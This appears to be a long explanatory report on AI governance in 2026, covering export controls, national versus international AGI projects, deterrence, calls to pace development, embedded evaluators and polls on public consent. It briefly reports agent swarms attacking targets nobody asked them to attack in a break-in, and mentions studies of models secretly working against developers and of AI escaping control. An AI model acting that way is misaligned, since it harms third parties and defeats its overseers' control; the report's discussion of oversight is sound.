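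The government was fighting Anthropic in court at the time, so it is understandable to suspect that it was punishing an old opponent. But it also asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6, which suggests that officials were worried about powerful models in general. Anthropic's own warnings may have contributed. Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026) cites a Financial Times count in which about five of every thousand words from Anthropic and Amodei in 2026 concerned risk, regulation or restrictions, roughly eight times the rate for OpenAI and Altman.

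The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with its new classifier. In exchange, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on procedures for future models, and report malicious activity. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his department could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or if circumstances changed.

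The order gave users abroad a strong argument for open weights. It shut out all foreigners, including people in allied countries as well as in China, even though Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. Some European lawmakers called Washington's power a "kill switch" and said the European Union needed its own AI. Nobody could have cut off access to a model that users had already downloaded, even if it turned out to be dangerous.

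## Should there be one project, several, or an international institution?

If only one project builds the most advanced AI, it has no rival and can take its time, but nobody else has the technology to resist its leaders if they abuse it. Several projects would limit each other's power, but each would have a reason to hurry. Proposals for international institutions are meant to avoid both problems, but they depend on the United States, and usually China, accepting limits that no other country can force on them.

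| Design | Who owns the system | Who can stop it | What happens to rivals | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One national project | The state, or companies working for it | The government that runs it | They merge at home and speed up abroad | A leader uses it to seize power |
| Several competing firms | Each firm's shareholders | The firm or its home government | They carry on | Each cuts corners to keep up |
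| International inspectorate | Firms or states, as now | The inspectorate, if states give it that power | They carry on under inspection | A state hides a project or expels the inspectors |
| International laboratory | Member states | The members' council | They compete with it, or states ban them | Faster rivals overtake it |
| Joint company | Member states, by investment | The largest investors | They join or build their own | The largest investor controls it |
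| Open shareholding | Investors around the world | The board or the home government | They carry on, and their governments can buy shares | The home government takes it over |
| Mutual sabotage | Each state or its firms | Any rival able to attack it | They risk attack if they get too far ahead | An attack starts a war |
| Coordinated pacing | Firms, as now | Firms by agreement, governments by law | They carry on at a limited speed | A firm or country cheats |

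### A single national project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for a single American project in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024. He expected AI to automate AI research within a few years and superintelligence to follow soon after. He predicted that the US government would be running some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028, because he thought it would not leave such a technology to a start-up, just as it would not have left the atomic bomb to one.

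Aschenbrenner thought no company could protect its model weights from Chinese intelligence services without the government's help. He also wanted a technology this powerful to be under an established chain of command, checked by the courts and Congress, rather than under a chief executive. Like Amodei, he wanted to use part of a secure lead to make the system safe. He thought the companies might work for the government much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, and did not expect outright nationalisation. Allied democracies would also take part.

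Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) expresses much less confidence in this kind of plan. Researchers at Forethought, the research group that published Davidson and colleagues' work on coups, agree that a merger would reduce racing between Western companies. But regulation could also reduce it somewhat, and competition gives companies reasons to be careful. They look for faults in one another's systems, publish safety research to appear responsible, and try to sell products that customers trust.

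Merging projects could help or hurt the United States in the race with China. Pooling all Western chips might speed up the American project and lengthen its lead, which would give it more time to pause later. But a merged project might also be more bureaucratic and less inventive, and China might respond by merging its own projects or by blockading Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. Forethought adds that a government that has justified the project by the need to beat China may find it very hard to slow down at the crucial moment, which counts against Aschenbrenner's hope of using the lead for safety.

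Security is also a weaker argument for a single project than it may seem. One project would have fewer systems to guard and could draw on the government's best protection, but it would also be a more valuable target, so attacks might come earlier and be more serious. Washington could instead impose the same strict security on several companies. Merging the companies' projects would probably do more to keep model weights from criminals and small states than from China, which has the skill to steal them and would have an even stronger motive.

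The researchers conclude that the risk of concentrated power weighs against a merger, though they call their note rough and their conclusion very uncertain. A single project would have no competitor with the expertise to expose it, and it could keep its strongest systems to itself, which is one of the routes to a coup that Davidson and colleagues describe. It would also be closer to the government, because a president has limited time and can oversee one project much more closely than five.

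A government could lessen this by letting other companies adapt the project's models and compete to sell them, or by forbidding the project to buy media companies or lobby politicians. But these protections would depend on rules. If the rules changed, the monopoly could stop selling good models, whereas a company with competitors has to sell them to survive.

Aschenbrenner would reply that American institutions have restrained presidents for two centuries, and that nothing comparable restrains the head of an AI company. But, as Ball argues, those restraints depended on people who could refuse to help. Anthropic, for example, refused the Pentagon's terms, and under a single project there would have been no independent company to do so.

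### Do rivals check each other or rush each other?

Competition between companies can spread good practices as well as bad ones. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that when someone joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He reports that after a few recruits have done so, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

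Amodei also admits that being ahead gives Anthropic more influence on other companies but speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks this is a bad trade-off. He argues that Anthropic's example pushes others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety, and he considers even the best current safety practices badly inadequate. He points out that Anthropic could set an example from second place, which Amodei concedes would work to some extent.

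There is also a simple statistical argument for fewer projects. Suppose each project has the same independent chance p of building an AI that escapes control and causes a catastrophe. With n projects,

chance of at least one catastrophe = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each project has a 2 percent risk of an accident, five projects together have a 9.6 percent risk of at least one. A merged project would be safer if its own risk were below 9.6 percent, but its risk might be higher if it worked in secret, had all five companies' chips and was under orders to beat China. The calculation also assumes that projects fail independently, so it overstates the risk of having several if they use similar methods and tend to fail together. It covers only accidents, and leaves out the danger that someone uses an obedient AI to take power.

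Outsiders can also act against a private company more easily than against a secret government programme. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and that the state's attorney general said 80 incidents, including the Hugging Face break-in, showed a "loss of control". A state would have much more trouble suing a classified federal project or learning about its failures.

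Competition helps only if the rivals are independent. Several companies that rent the same data centres, buy the same chips and answer to the same president could all be stopped or commandeered at once. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* therefore recommends spreading data centres and the essential parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries, and keeping frontier AI available to many parties within each country and abroad.

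### An inspectorate, a laboratory or a joint company

Proposals for international control usually borrow from one of three existing models, which would do very different jobs.

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, measure the nuclear material that countries declare, install seals and cameras, and check that nobody has diverted any of it to weapons. The agency owns no weapons or power stations itself. An AI version would count chips in large data centres, check what companies train on them, and test the resulting models. Altman proposed such an agency in 2023.

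Inspection works fairly well for uranium because uranium is scarce and enriching it takes special equipment. The closest equivalent in AI is a large cluster of chips, which inspectors could find by its size and electricity use. Model weights are much harder to track, and better methods steadily reduce the number of chips a hidden project would need. The IAEA also can't force a state to comply. North Korea expelled its inspectors in 2002, left the Non-Proliferation Treaty the next year and tested a bomb in 2006.

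CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, is a model for countries building advanced AI jointly. Twelve states founded it in 1954. Members pay roughly according to their national income but have one vote each, and its founding convention forbids military work and requires it to make its results public. A CERN for AI would bring researchers and chips from many countries into one laboratory owned by all those countries.

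An international AI laboratory modelled on CERN would have to drop CERN's rule on publication for any result that could help someone build a weapon. No company competes with CERN to find new particles, but an AI laboratory would have to keep up with companies that spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres, or persuade governments to ban them from developing frontier AI. A ban would make the laboratory the world's only frontier project, and all the worries about a monopoly would then apply to it, even with many governments on its council.

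Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, favours combining three institutions. In interviews in early 2025 he called for a CERN-like research collaboration on the last steps to AGI, an IAEA-like institute to monitor unsafe projects, and a broader body of many countries, something like a technical United Nations. One objection to a joint laboratory on its own is that outsiders could overtake it, and the monitoring institute could prevent that. But governments would have to create all three institutions, and they have not yet agreed on any of them.

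The third model is Intelsat, which the United States and ten other countries set up in 1964 to own and run communications satellites. Members invested in proportion to their use of the system and had votes in proportion to their investment. The American member, a company called Comsat, began with a share of about 61 percent. An AI version would be a jointly owned company whose members shared the costs, the revenue and access to the models.

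The United States is more likely to accept an AI project modeled on Intelsat, the international satellite consortium, than a laboratory where it has one vote among many, because it could keep the largest share. Its allies would be part-owners instead of customers. But with 61 percent of the votes, its initial share in Intelsat, the United States could approve anything that needed only a simple majority, so the allies' protection would depend on which decisions required a larger majority. Rivals could also stay out, as the Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat before helping to found a competing network, Intersputnik, in 1971.

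Forethought explores this kind of project in more detail in *The International AGI Project Series* (2026). One of its notes, *An international project to develop AGI*, includes a draft treaty in plain English, which is unusual for proposals on this scale. The author tentatively considers such a project feasible and desirable, but says the note is unfinished and that he does not plan to continue it.

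Joint ownership partly addresses Forethought's earlier objection to a single Western project, because one president would no longer control it alone. It helps much less if all the data centres are in the United States, because the US government could take them over and ignore the other members' votes. A joint company would share control more reliably if several members held chips and copies of the weights, though each extra copy would also need guarding. According to published accounts, China's new organisation in Shanghai has neither inspectors nor a frontier model, so it doesn't face these difficulties.

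### Spreading ownership through shares

The philosopher Nick Bostrom doubts that governments could set up anything like CERN or Intelsat in time if AGI is only a few years away. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), he proposes building on existing companies. One or more corporations would develop AGI, and people, funds and governments worldwide could buy shares in them. The home government would set safety rules and commit not to seize the companies, and the companies would strengthen their own governance.

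Bostrom admits this is very imperfect but thinks it is more practical than the alternatives and includes more people than a national project. It could also reduce hostility between countries. A government that owns part of a foreign AI company gains when the company succeeds, so it has less reason to sabotage it or start a rival.

Selling shares in an AI company to foreign governments would spread its profits better than control over it. Suppose the company is worth $1 trillion and a government buys 0.1 percent of it for $1 billion. If AGI makes the company 50 times as valuable, the stake is worth $50 billion, which could transform a small country's budget, but the government would still have at most 0.1 percent of the votes. A country that could not afford shares would get nothing unless someone gave it shares.

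Anthropic's stock market listing moved it closer to Bostrom's design, but that design depends heavily on the home government's restraint. Foreign shareholders could not have prevented the June order that cut foreigners off from Anthropic's newest models. The more valuable AGI looked, the more tempted a government would be to break its promise and take the company.

### Deterrence between rival projects

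In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who later joined Meta, assume that the great powers won't share control. They argue that a state close to a decisive lead in AI would threaten its rivals' survival, so the rivals would sabotage its project before it gained that lead. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither side could launch a nuclear attack without being destroyed in return.

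A rival could escalate from spying to secretly corrupting a training run, then to openly attacking a data centre's power supply with hacking tools, and finally to bombing the site. If every state expects this, that should deter them all from trying to dominate. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang therefore advise against an American project modelled on the Manhattan Project, because China would notice it and try to stop it. They want governments to make their warnings explicit, build data centres away from cities, and keep chips and dangerous models from terrorists.

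Deterrence requires each side to know what the other is doing, and AI progress is much harder to see than a missile launch. Even an invited evaluator with access to internal data and staff struggles to measure it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had before October 2025, but the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). A foreign spy agency would usually know less, so a government relying on it might strike too early or too late.

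Sabotage may also achieve little. The victim can keep copies of its model weights elsewhere, spread its chips across many sites and move some underground. These precautions would also make the project harder for inspectors to find. Mutual assured destruction worked because each side could still retaliate after an attack, whereas a saboteur has to act before the rival succeeds. This encourages early attacks based on uncertain evidence, and bombing a data centre in a nuclear-armed country could start the war that deterrence is meant to prevent.

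Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centres in the UAE show that data centres are vulnerable, but the strikes were part of an ordinary conflict and did not test whether the threat of attack can hold back an AI project. MAIM is more convincing as a warning against seeking a monopoly than as a plan for staying safe without one.

### Pacing without a merger

In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed that separate companies slow down together. Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind about how fast to develop AI. First, AI had been improving much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. Second, in the Hugging Face break-in, a swarm of agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions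 of dollars in damage.

In 2023 he thought a pause made little sense, because models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. Now he thinks an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk. He is asking companies to take enough time to make each model safe, not to stop training models.

His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order. Each company would give outside evaluators nearly the same access as its employees. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress. They would need the government's help, since some such agreements may be illegal. Finally, democracies would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments, to the extent that they could verify compliance. He would keep the chip controls on China during a slowdown, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic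 co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

Altman agreed and promised to admit evaluators as well. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" but added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. That would do little about Amodei's first worry, because a company that keeps its best model for its own researchers can still use it to build the next one. The public would also know less about the model.

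In November Amodei turned the plan into principles for a law, including speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development. The law would also require risk assessments, embedded evaluators, and the outside testing he had proposed in June. Mowshowitz supports most of this but doubts that a required risk report would constrain a company that wanted to evade it. He notes that Anthropic itself wrote one safety document to satisfy California's law and keeps another that reflects its real policy.

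### Have the companies kept their promises on evaluators?

Anthropic has gone further than OpenAI. On 15 October 2026, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun giving six evaluators from METR access similar to an employee's. They have company computers, office space and internal tools, and employees may talk to them as they would to a colleague who works on the same risks. They may not see customers' data or legally privileged material, and they usually may not see the details of how the models are built.

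An evaluator's right to publish is at least as important as its access. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, though it can remove information in narrow categories agreed in advance. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks the removals were justified. Other evaluators have fewer rights. The biosecurity group SecureBio, for example, needs Anthropic's approval before it publishes.

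Anthropic compares the arrangement to the government examiners who work inside large banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objects that large banks get teams of examiners with decades of practice, and that six people cannot audit a frontier laboratory. Bank examiners also work for a regulator that can penalise the bank, whereas METR is there because Anthropic invited it.

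OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, announced a pilot with four organisations. Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR is studying alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and error), and Goodfire is studying what happens inside models as they train. Transluce is checking whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception and similar behaviour. Its pilot lasts six weeks, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

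These investigations are useful, but they fall short of what Altman promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, who says that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to tell OpenAI before they discuss anything substantial. That could deter employees who have something to report. OpenAI responds that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for such programmes exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the access over time.

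*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) praises the choice of partners but concludes that the pilot does not meet Altman's pledge. OpenAI presented the pilot as fulfilling the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which AI companies promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators. It did not mention what Altman had said in September.

METR's study of Anthropic's speed gives some idea of what outside access can achieve. Through it, the public learned that Anthropic had been accelerating while its chief executive called for the industry to slow down. METR attributed about 80 percent of the speed-up to the use of AI, though it was very unsure of that number. The study began before the September pledge and is separate from the embedded team, as Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish points out in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development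 Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

However, the public could not check the finding. METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. McCandlish replied that publishing the causes of the speed-up could show other developers how to go faster. This worry is reasonable, but withholding the evidence could also protect Anthropic's trade secrets, and only people who have seen the evidence can judge which motive mattered more.

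In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought those models might already have crossed the threshold that Anthropic had set as an early warning. An evaluator can publish such a disagreement, but under the published terms the company still decides whether to stop a training run.

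## What say does the public have?

OpenAI and Anthropic have asked members of the public how their models should behave. Neither has let the public decide whether to build more powerful models, although polls suggest that many Americans have doubts about building them.

### Writing rules for a chatbot

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to help write a "constitution" for an AI model. In Anthropic's training method, a constitution is a list of written principles. A grader model picks which of two answers better fits a principle, and the model in training learns to give that kind of answer. Anthropic's employees had written the existing list.

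In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) describe how 1,002 participants used Polis, an online platform, to vote on short statements about how an AI should behave. After 30 votes, participants could add their own statements. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The participants resembled American adults in age, gender, income and region, but the organisers had screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI.

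The organisers removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and requests that training could not satisfy, which left 275 statements. Software then sorted the participants into two groups with similar voting patterns, A and B, and the organisers scored each statement:

score = share of group A that agrees × share of group B that agrees

Suppose 65 percent of participants are in group A, and 95 percent of group A but only 30 percent of group B agree with a statement. About 72 percent of all participants agree, but the score is only 0.29, below the cut-off of about 0.72.

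*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) calls the experiment promising but objects that it amounts to "a kind of rule by the majority". The scoring partly addresses this objection, because the larger group cannot outvote the smaller one. But it does not protect minorities too small to form a group, and it leaves out the questions on which people disagree most. Participants were split over whether an AI should put the common good before individual rights, so neither position went into the constitution. A chatbot still has to answer questions about such conflicts, and the rest of its training will shape what it tells people.

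Anthropic trained two small research models, one on the public's constitution and one on its own. According to Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI*, the two constitutions shared about half their ideas. The models did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, but the model trained on the public's constitution showed less bias on all nine social dimensions tested, especially disability. Anthropic later added one principle from this work, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution of its Claude 3 models.

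The participants had real influence over the content of an experimental list, but the organisers chose who took part, wrote 21 example statements, rewrote the winning statements for training, and set the cut-off so that the public's list would contain as many ideas as Anthropic's. They disclosed these choices and admitted doubts about some of them. Anthropic still writes the constitution that governs its products. In *Claude's new constitution*, the company describes this document as the "final authority" on how Claude should behave. The public can read the constitution and send comments.

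### OpenAI's grants and surveys

OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023) offered ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in democratic ways of deciding what rules AI systems should follow. SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that the grants covered only how models behave, though OpenAI acknowledged that other matters, such as AI's economic impact, could also benefit from democratic oversight. Nearly 1,000 teams applied, and a committee of OpenAI employees and outside experts chose the winners.

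OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) reports that many grant teams found people's views changed often, even from one day to the next. Some found that participants recruited online were more optimistic about AI, and most had trouble reaching people with poor access to technology. A team called Collective Dialogues produced guidelines, including on vaccine information, that more than 72 percent of Democrats, independents and Republicans alike supported. In each of its sessions, a few people strongly opposed any restriction on a chatbot's answers, and the majority outvoted them.

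The grants paid for prototypes, and OpenAI set up a team to connect such work to its products. *Collective alignment*, which the company published in August 2025, describes a fuller test. OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States, and compared their preferences with its Model Spec.

Each participant ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts and explained the rankings, without reviewing the Spec itself. An OpenAI model then ranked the same answers by applying the Spec, and its rankings matched theirs about 80 percent of the time. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

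The 80 percent figure is weak evidence that the public endorses OpenAI's rules, because OpenAI chose the prompts, generated the answers and used its own model to interpret the Spec. Its researchers turned the disagreements into proposed changes but did not check the final proposals with the participants. After an internal review, OpenAI adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest, either on principle or because it considered them impractical. It also said it would be less likely to accept changes to its highest-ranking rules.

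This exercise changed the company's official document, which the grants did not. But none of the participants in these projects could overrule the company, delay a release or stop a model from being built. Keeping Altman's April 2026 pledge that AI laboratories alone should not settle the key decisions would require giving the public that kind of power.

### Whom do Americans want in charge?

Pollsters get different answers about who should oversee AI depending on the choices they offer. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News poll of 1,001 registered voters from December 2025. In that poll, 28 percent wanted the technology industry to oversee AI, 26 percent state governments, 24 percent Congress and 11 percent the president. About one in ten wanted no regulation.

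Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 adults that autumn for Max Tegmark's Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI. When the list of possible decision-makers included scientific bodies, international scientific organisations came first, followed by national regulators, independent scientific organisations and then AI companies.

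Neither AI companies nor the federal government is widely trusted on AI. In September 2026, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 74 percent of American adults had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. In a Fox News poll reported in Bevan's *To AI or Not To AI?* (2026), 63 percent of voters lacked confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly.

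Most people want more regulation anyway. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,330 adult citizens and found that 65 percent, including majorities of both parties, thought the government had done too little. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that in August, 59 percent wanted strict regulation and 25 percent wanted minimal regulation. Someone can expect the government to regulate badly and still think that leaving the companies alone would be worse.

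Advocacy groups report similar results. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), from the AI Policy Institute, reports that voters preferred mandatory safety standards to every alternative they were offered. The institute chose those alternatives, so Quinnipiac's finding that 86 percent support independent safety standards is better evidence.

### Should anyone build superintelligence?

Most people have no settled opinion about a technology that does not exist, so Bryson Gillette first described it to respondents, defining "superhuman AI" as systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks". It also told them that many researchers think such systems could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks, that supporters expect enormous benefits, and that critics warn of extreme risks.

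Bryson Gillette classed 64 percent of adults as "not bought in" to superhuman AI. That figure includes the 30 percent who said nobody should ever develop it. The other 34 percent or so rejected the present terms but would allow it once developers had confirmed that it was safe and controllable. Only 16 percent wanted companies to develop it through normal business processes or as fast as possible.

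In the same survey, nearly three-quarters of respondents supported slow, heavily regulated development, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until safety is proven. Many people must have supported both, so these answers are better evidence of a general wish for caution than of a preference for one policy over the other.

Polls from sponsors that aren't campaigning on the issue show the same caution. When Quinnipiac asked about the pace of AI, 30 percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47 percent wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that Americans wanted to slow AI but not stop it. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reported an AP-NORC poll in which 64 percent of US adults called the pace too fast.

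Shortly before the November 2026 elections, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported that over half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. In a 2023 AI Policy Institute poll of 1,118 Americans, reported by Vox, 63 percent wanted regulation to prevent superintelligent AI. The questions differ too much to show whether opposition has changed.

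### What happens when a question mentions China?

Pollsters have put the argument about falling behind China to Americans in several ways.

| Poll | Sample | How the question was put | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026 | US adults | Require safety standards even if this slows development | 86% support, 9% oppose |
| Fox News, in Balara, 2025 | 1,001 registered voters | Develop AI carefully, or rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% carefully, 20% rapidly |
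| AI Policy Institute, in Vox, 2023 | 1,118 Americans | Restrict how powerful models can become, at the risk of falling behind China | 67% agree, 14% disagree |
| AP-NORC, in Los Angeles Times, 2026 | US adults | How important is it for the government to prioritise competing with China? | Slightly under half say extremely or very important |
| Bryson Gillette, 2025 | 2,000 US adults | Is competing with other countries a good reason to develop superhuman AI? | 59% say it is |

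Support for caution is lower in the questions that name China, but the polls also differ in date, sample and subject. To isolate the effect of naming China, a pollster would have to ask two random halves of one sample the same question, mentioning China in only one version. Support for competition is highest when respondents can endorse it without giving anything up, as in Bryson Gillette's question. When they have to choose between competition and caution, most choose caution.

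Opinion also divides by party. Pew Research Center (2026) found in June that 54 percent of Republicans and 34 percent of Democrats thought American leadership in AI was highly important. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said the same of keeping AI under human control. Most Americans seem to rank human control above staying ahead, which Altman's 2024 programme put first.

### "No one voted for this"

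Garrison Lovely, who writes Obsolete, argues that companies running experiments like Anthropic's ask people how they would adjust a machine but not whether it should exist. He calls these experiments "market research" because the company decides whether and how to use the answers. In his view, a legitimate process would begin with the decision to build AI that can replace human workers. He writes that no one voted for this, "nor would they if given the chance".

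His first claim is correct, but the polls do not settle the second, because the answer would depend largely on what people were asked. Lovely asks whether any public would choose a technology designed to replace its own labour. An opponent could ask about medicine instead, since 83 percent of Bryson Gillette's sample called curing diseases a good reason to develop expert-level AI.

One reply is that voters have already elected governments that can legislate. Congress could ban superintelligence, and democracies normally let people invent things without asking first, just as no electorate had to approve the printing press. But democracies require advance approval for dangerous technologies, such as new drugs and nuclear power stations, and the AI companies themselves warn of catastrophe. Elections are also a poor way to express a view on one issue. AP-NORC found that few Americans think either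 major party handles AI better, so a voter who wants a different policy may not know whom to vote for. The public could still stop the companies through legislation, but that doesn't mean it has agreed to their plans.

Defenders can also point out that OpenAI's billion or so users chose to sign up. This is good evidence that people want chatbots, but weak evidence that they want superintelligence, which nobody can buy yet. Someone who pays for help with an essay is not agreeing to put everyone else at risk, and people who never use the product would bear that risk too. Investors do fund the pursuit of superintelligence, but investing gives wealthy people far more say than others.

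The most serious reply is that one country's vote does not bind another. If Americans voted to stop, Chinese developers, only months behind, could carry on. Voters should hear this reason to doubt a national ban before they decide, but it does not justify leaving the decision to a few executives. Vox points to the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, in which rival powers agreed to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit before anyone had stationed them there. Americans are divided over whether to coordinate AI regulation with other countries. In a Fox News poll of 1,002 voters, reported in Fox News' *Pope Leo XIV warns Silicon Valley about artificial intelligence regulation* (2026), 51 percent wanted to coordinate and 49 percent wanted to act alone.

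The reply also counts against letting Americans decide by themselves. Their vote would not bind China, and nobody in Kenya or Brazil consented to what American companies are building. A vote in one country would make the decision more democratic for its own citizens but leave most of the people affected without a say.

### What could citizens decide, and how quickly?

Lovely suggests a citizens' assembly or a referendum on whether to let AI improve itself. In a citizens' assembly, randomly chosen members of the public hear from experts, debate and make recommendations. Ireland used one to consider its constitutional ban on abortion. The assembly's 99 citizens spent five weekends on the subject between November 2016 and April 2017. A referendum followed in May 2018, and a new abortion law passed that December.

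That took about two years. At the pace since early 2024, first place on Epoch AI's index would change hands about a dozen times in two years, so an assembly could not usefully judge individual models. It could decide longer-lasting questions, such as whether anyone may build superintelligence, how strong the evidence of human control must be, and who should share the profits.

Many poll respondents know little about AI, a weakness that an assembly would also address. In Bryson Gillette's survey, 79 percent of those who knew most about current AI's abilities called possible human extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48 percent of those who knew least. Informed citizens might therefore be more cautious. But 52 percent of people who work in AI supported unrestricted development, so knowledge doesn't always make people more cautious, and the choice of experts could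 sway an assembly's result.

Legislatures can be much faster when the question is narrow. Lazar and Pascal cite human cloning as a technology that societies have chosen to hold back. In November 2001 a British court found a gap in the law on cloned embryos, and Parliament banned reproductive cloning 19 days later. The European Union's AI Act, which covers thousands of different products, took more than three years from proposal to entry into force.

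A ban on superintelligence would be harder to write and pass than the cloning ban. When Parliament banned cloning, it could name the exact act it was forbidding, and few companies stood to lose money. There is no agreed measure of superintelligence, and some of the world's most valuable companies would oppose the law. A legislature could start with a temporary limit, such as requiring a licence for the largest training runs, and ask an assembly to advise on when to lift it. The public would then decide before developers went ahead, rather than having to catch up afterwards. The limit would slow progress on useful things such as medicines, and the country might lose its lead if others did not follow.

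Amodei argues that legislation is too slow. This is a reasonable objection to having Congress regulate how a chatbot behaves, but a weaker one to having it decide whether companies may build superintelligence, because Congress would not need to revisit that decision with every new model.

A referendum would be slower in the United States, because the Constitution does not provide for a national one. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, lets citizens put proposed laws to a statewide vote. The next regular date for such a vote is November 2028. Amodei's forecast is that companies may already have built what he calls a "country of geniuses" by then.
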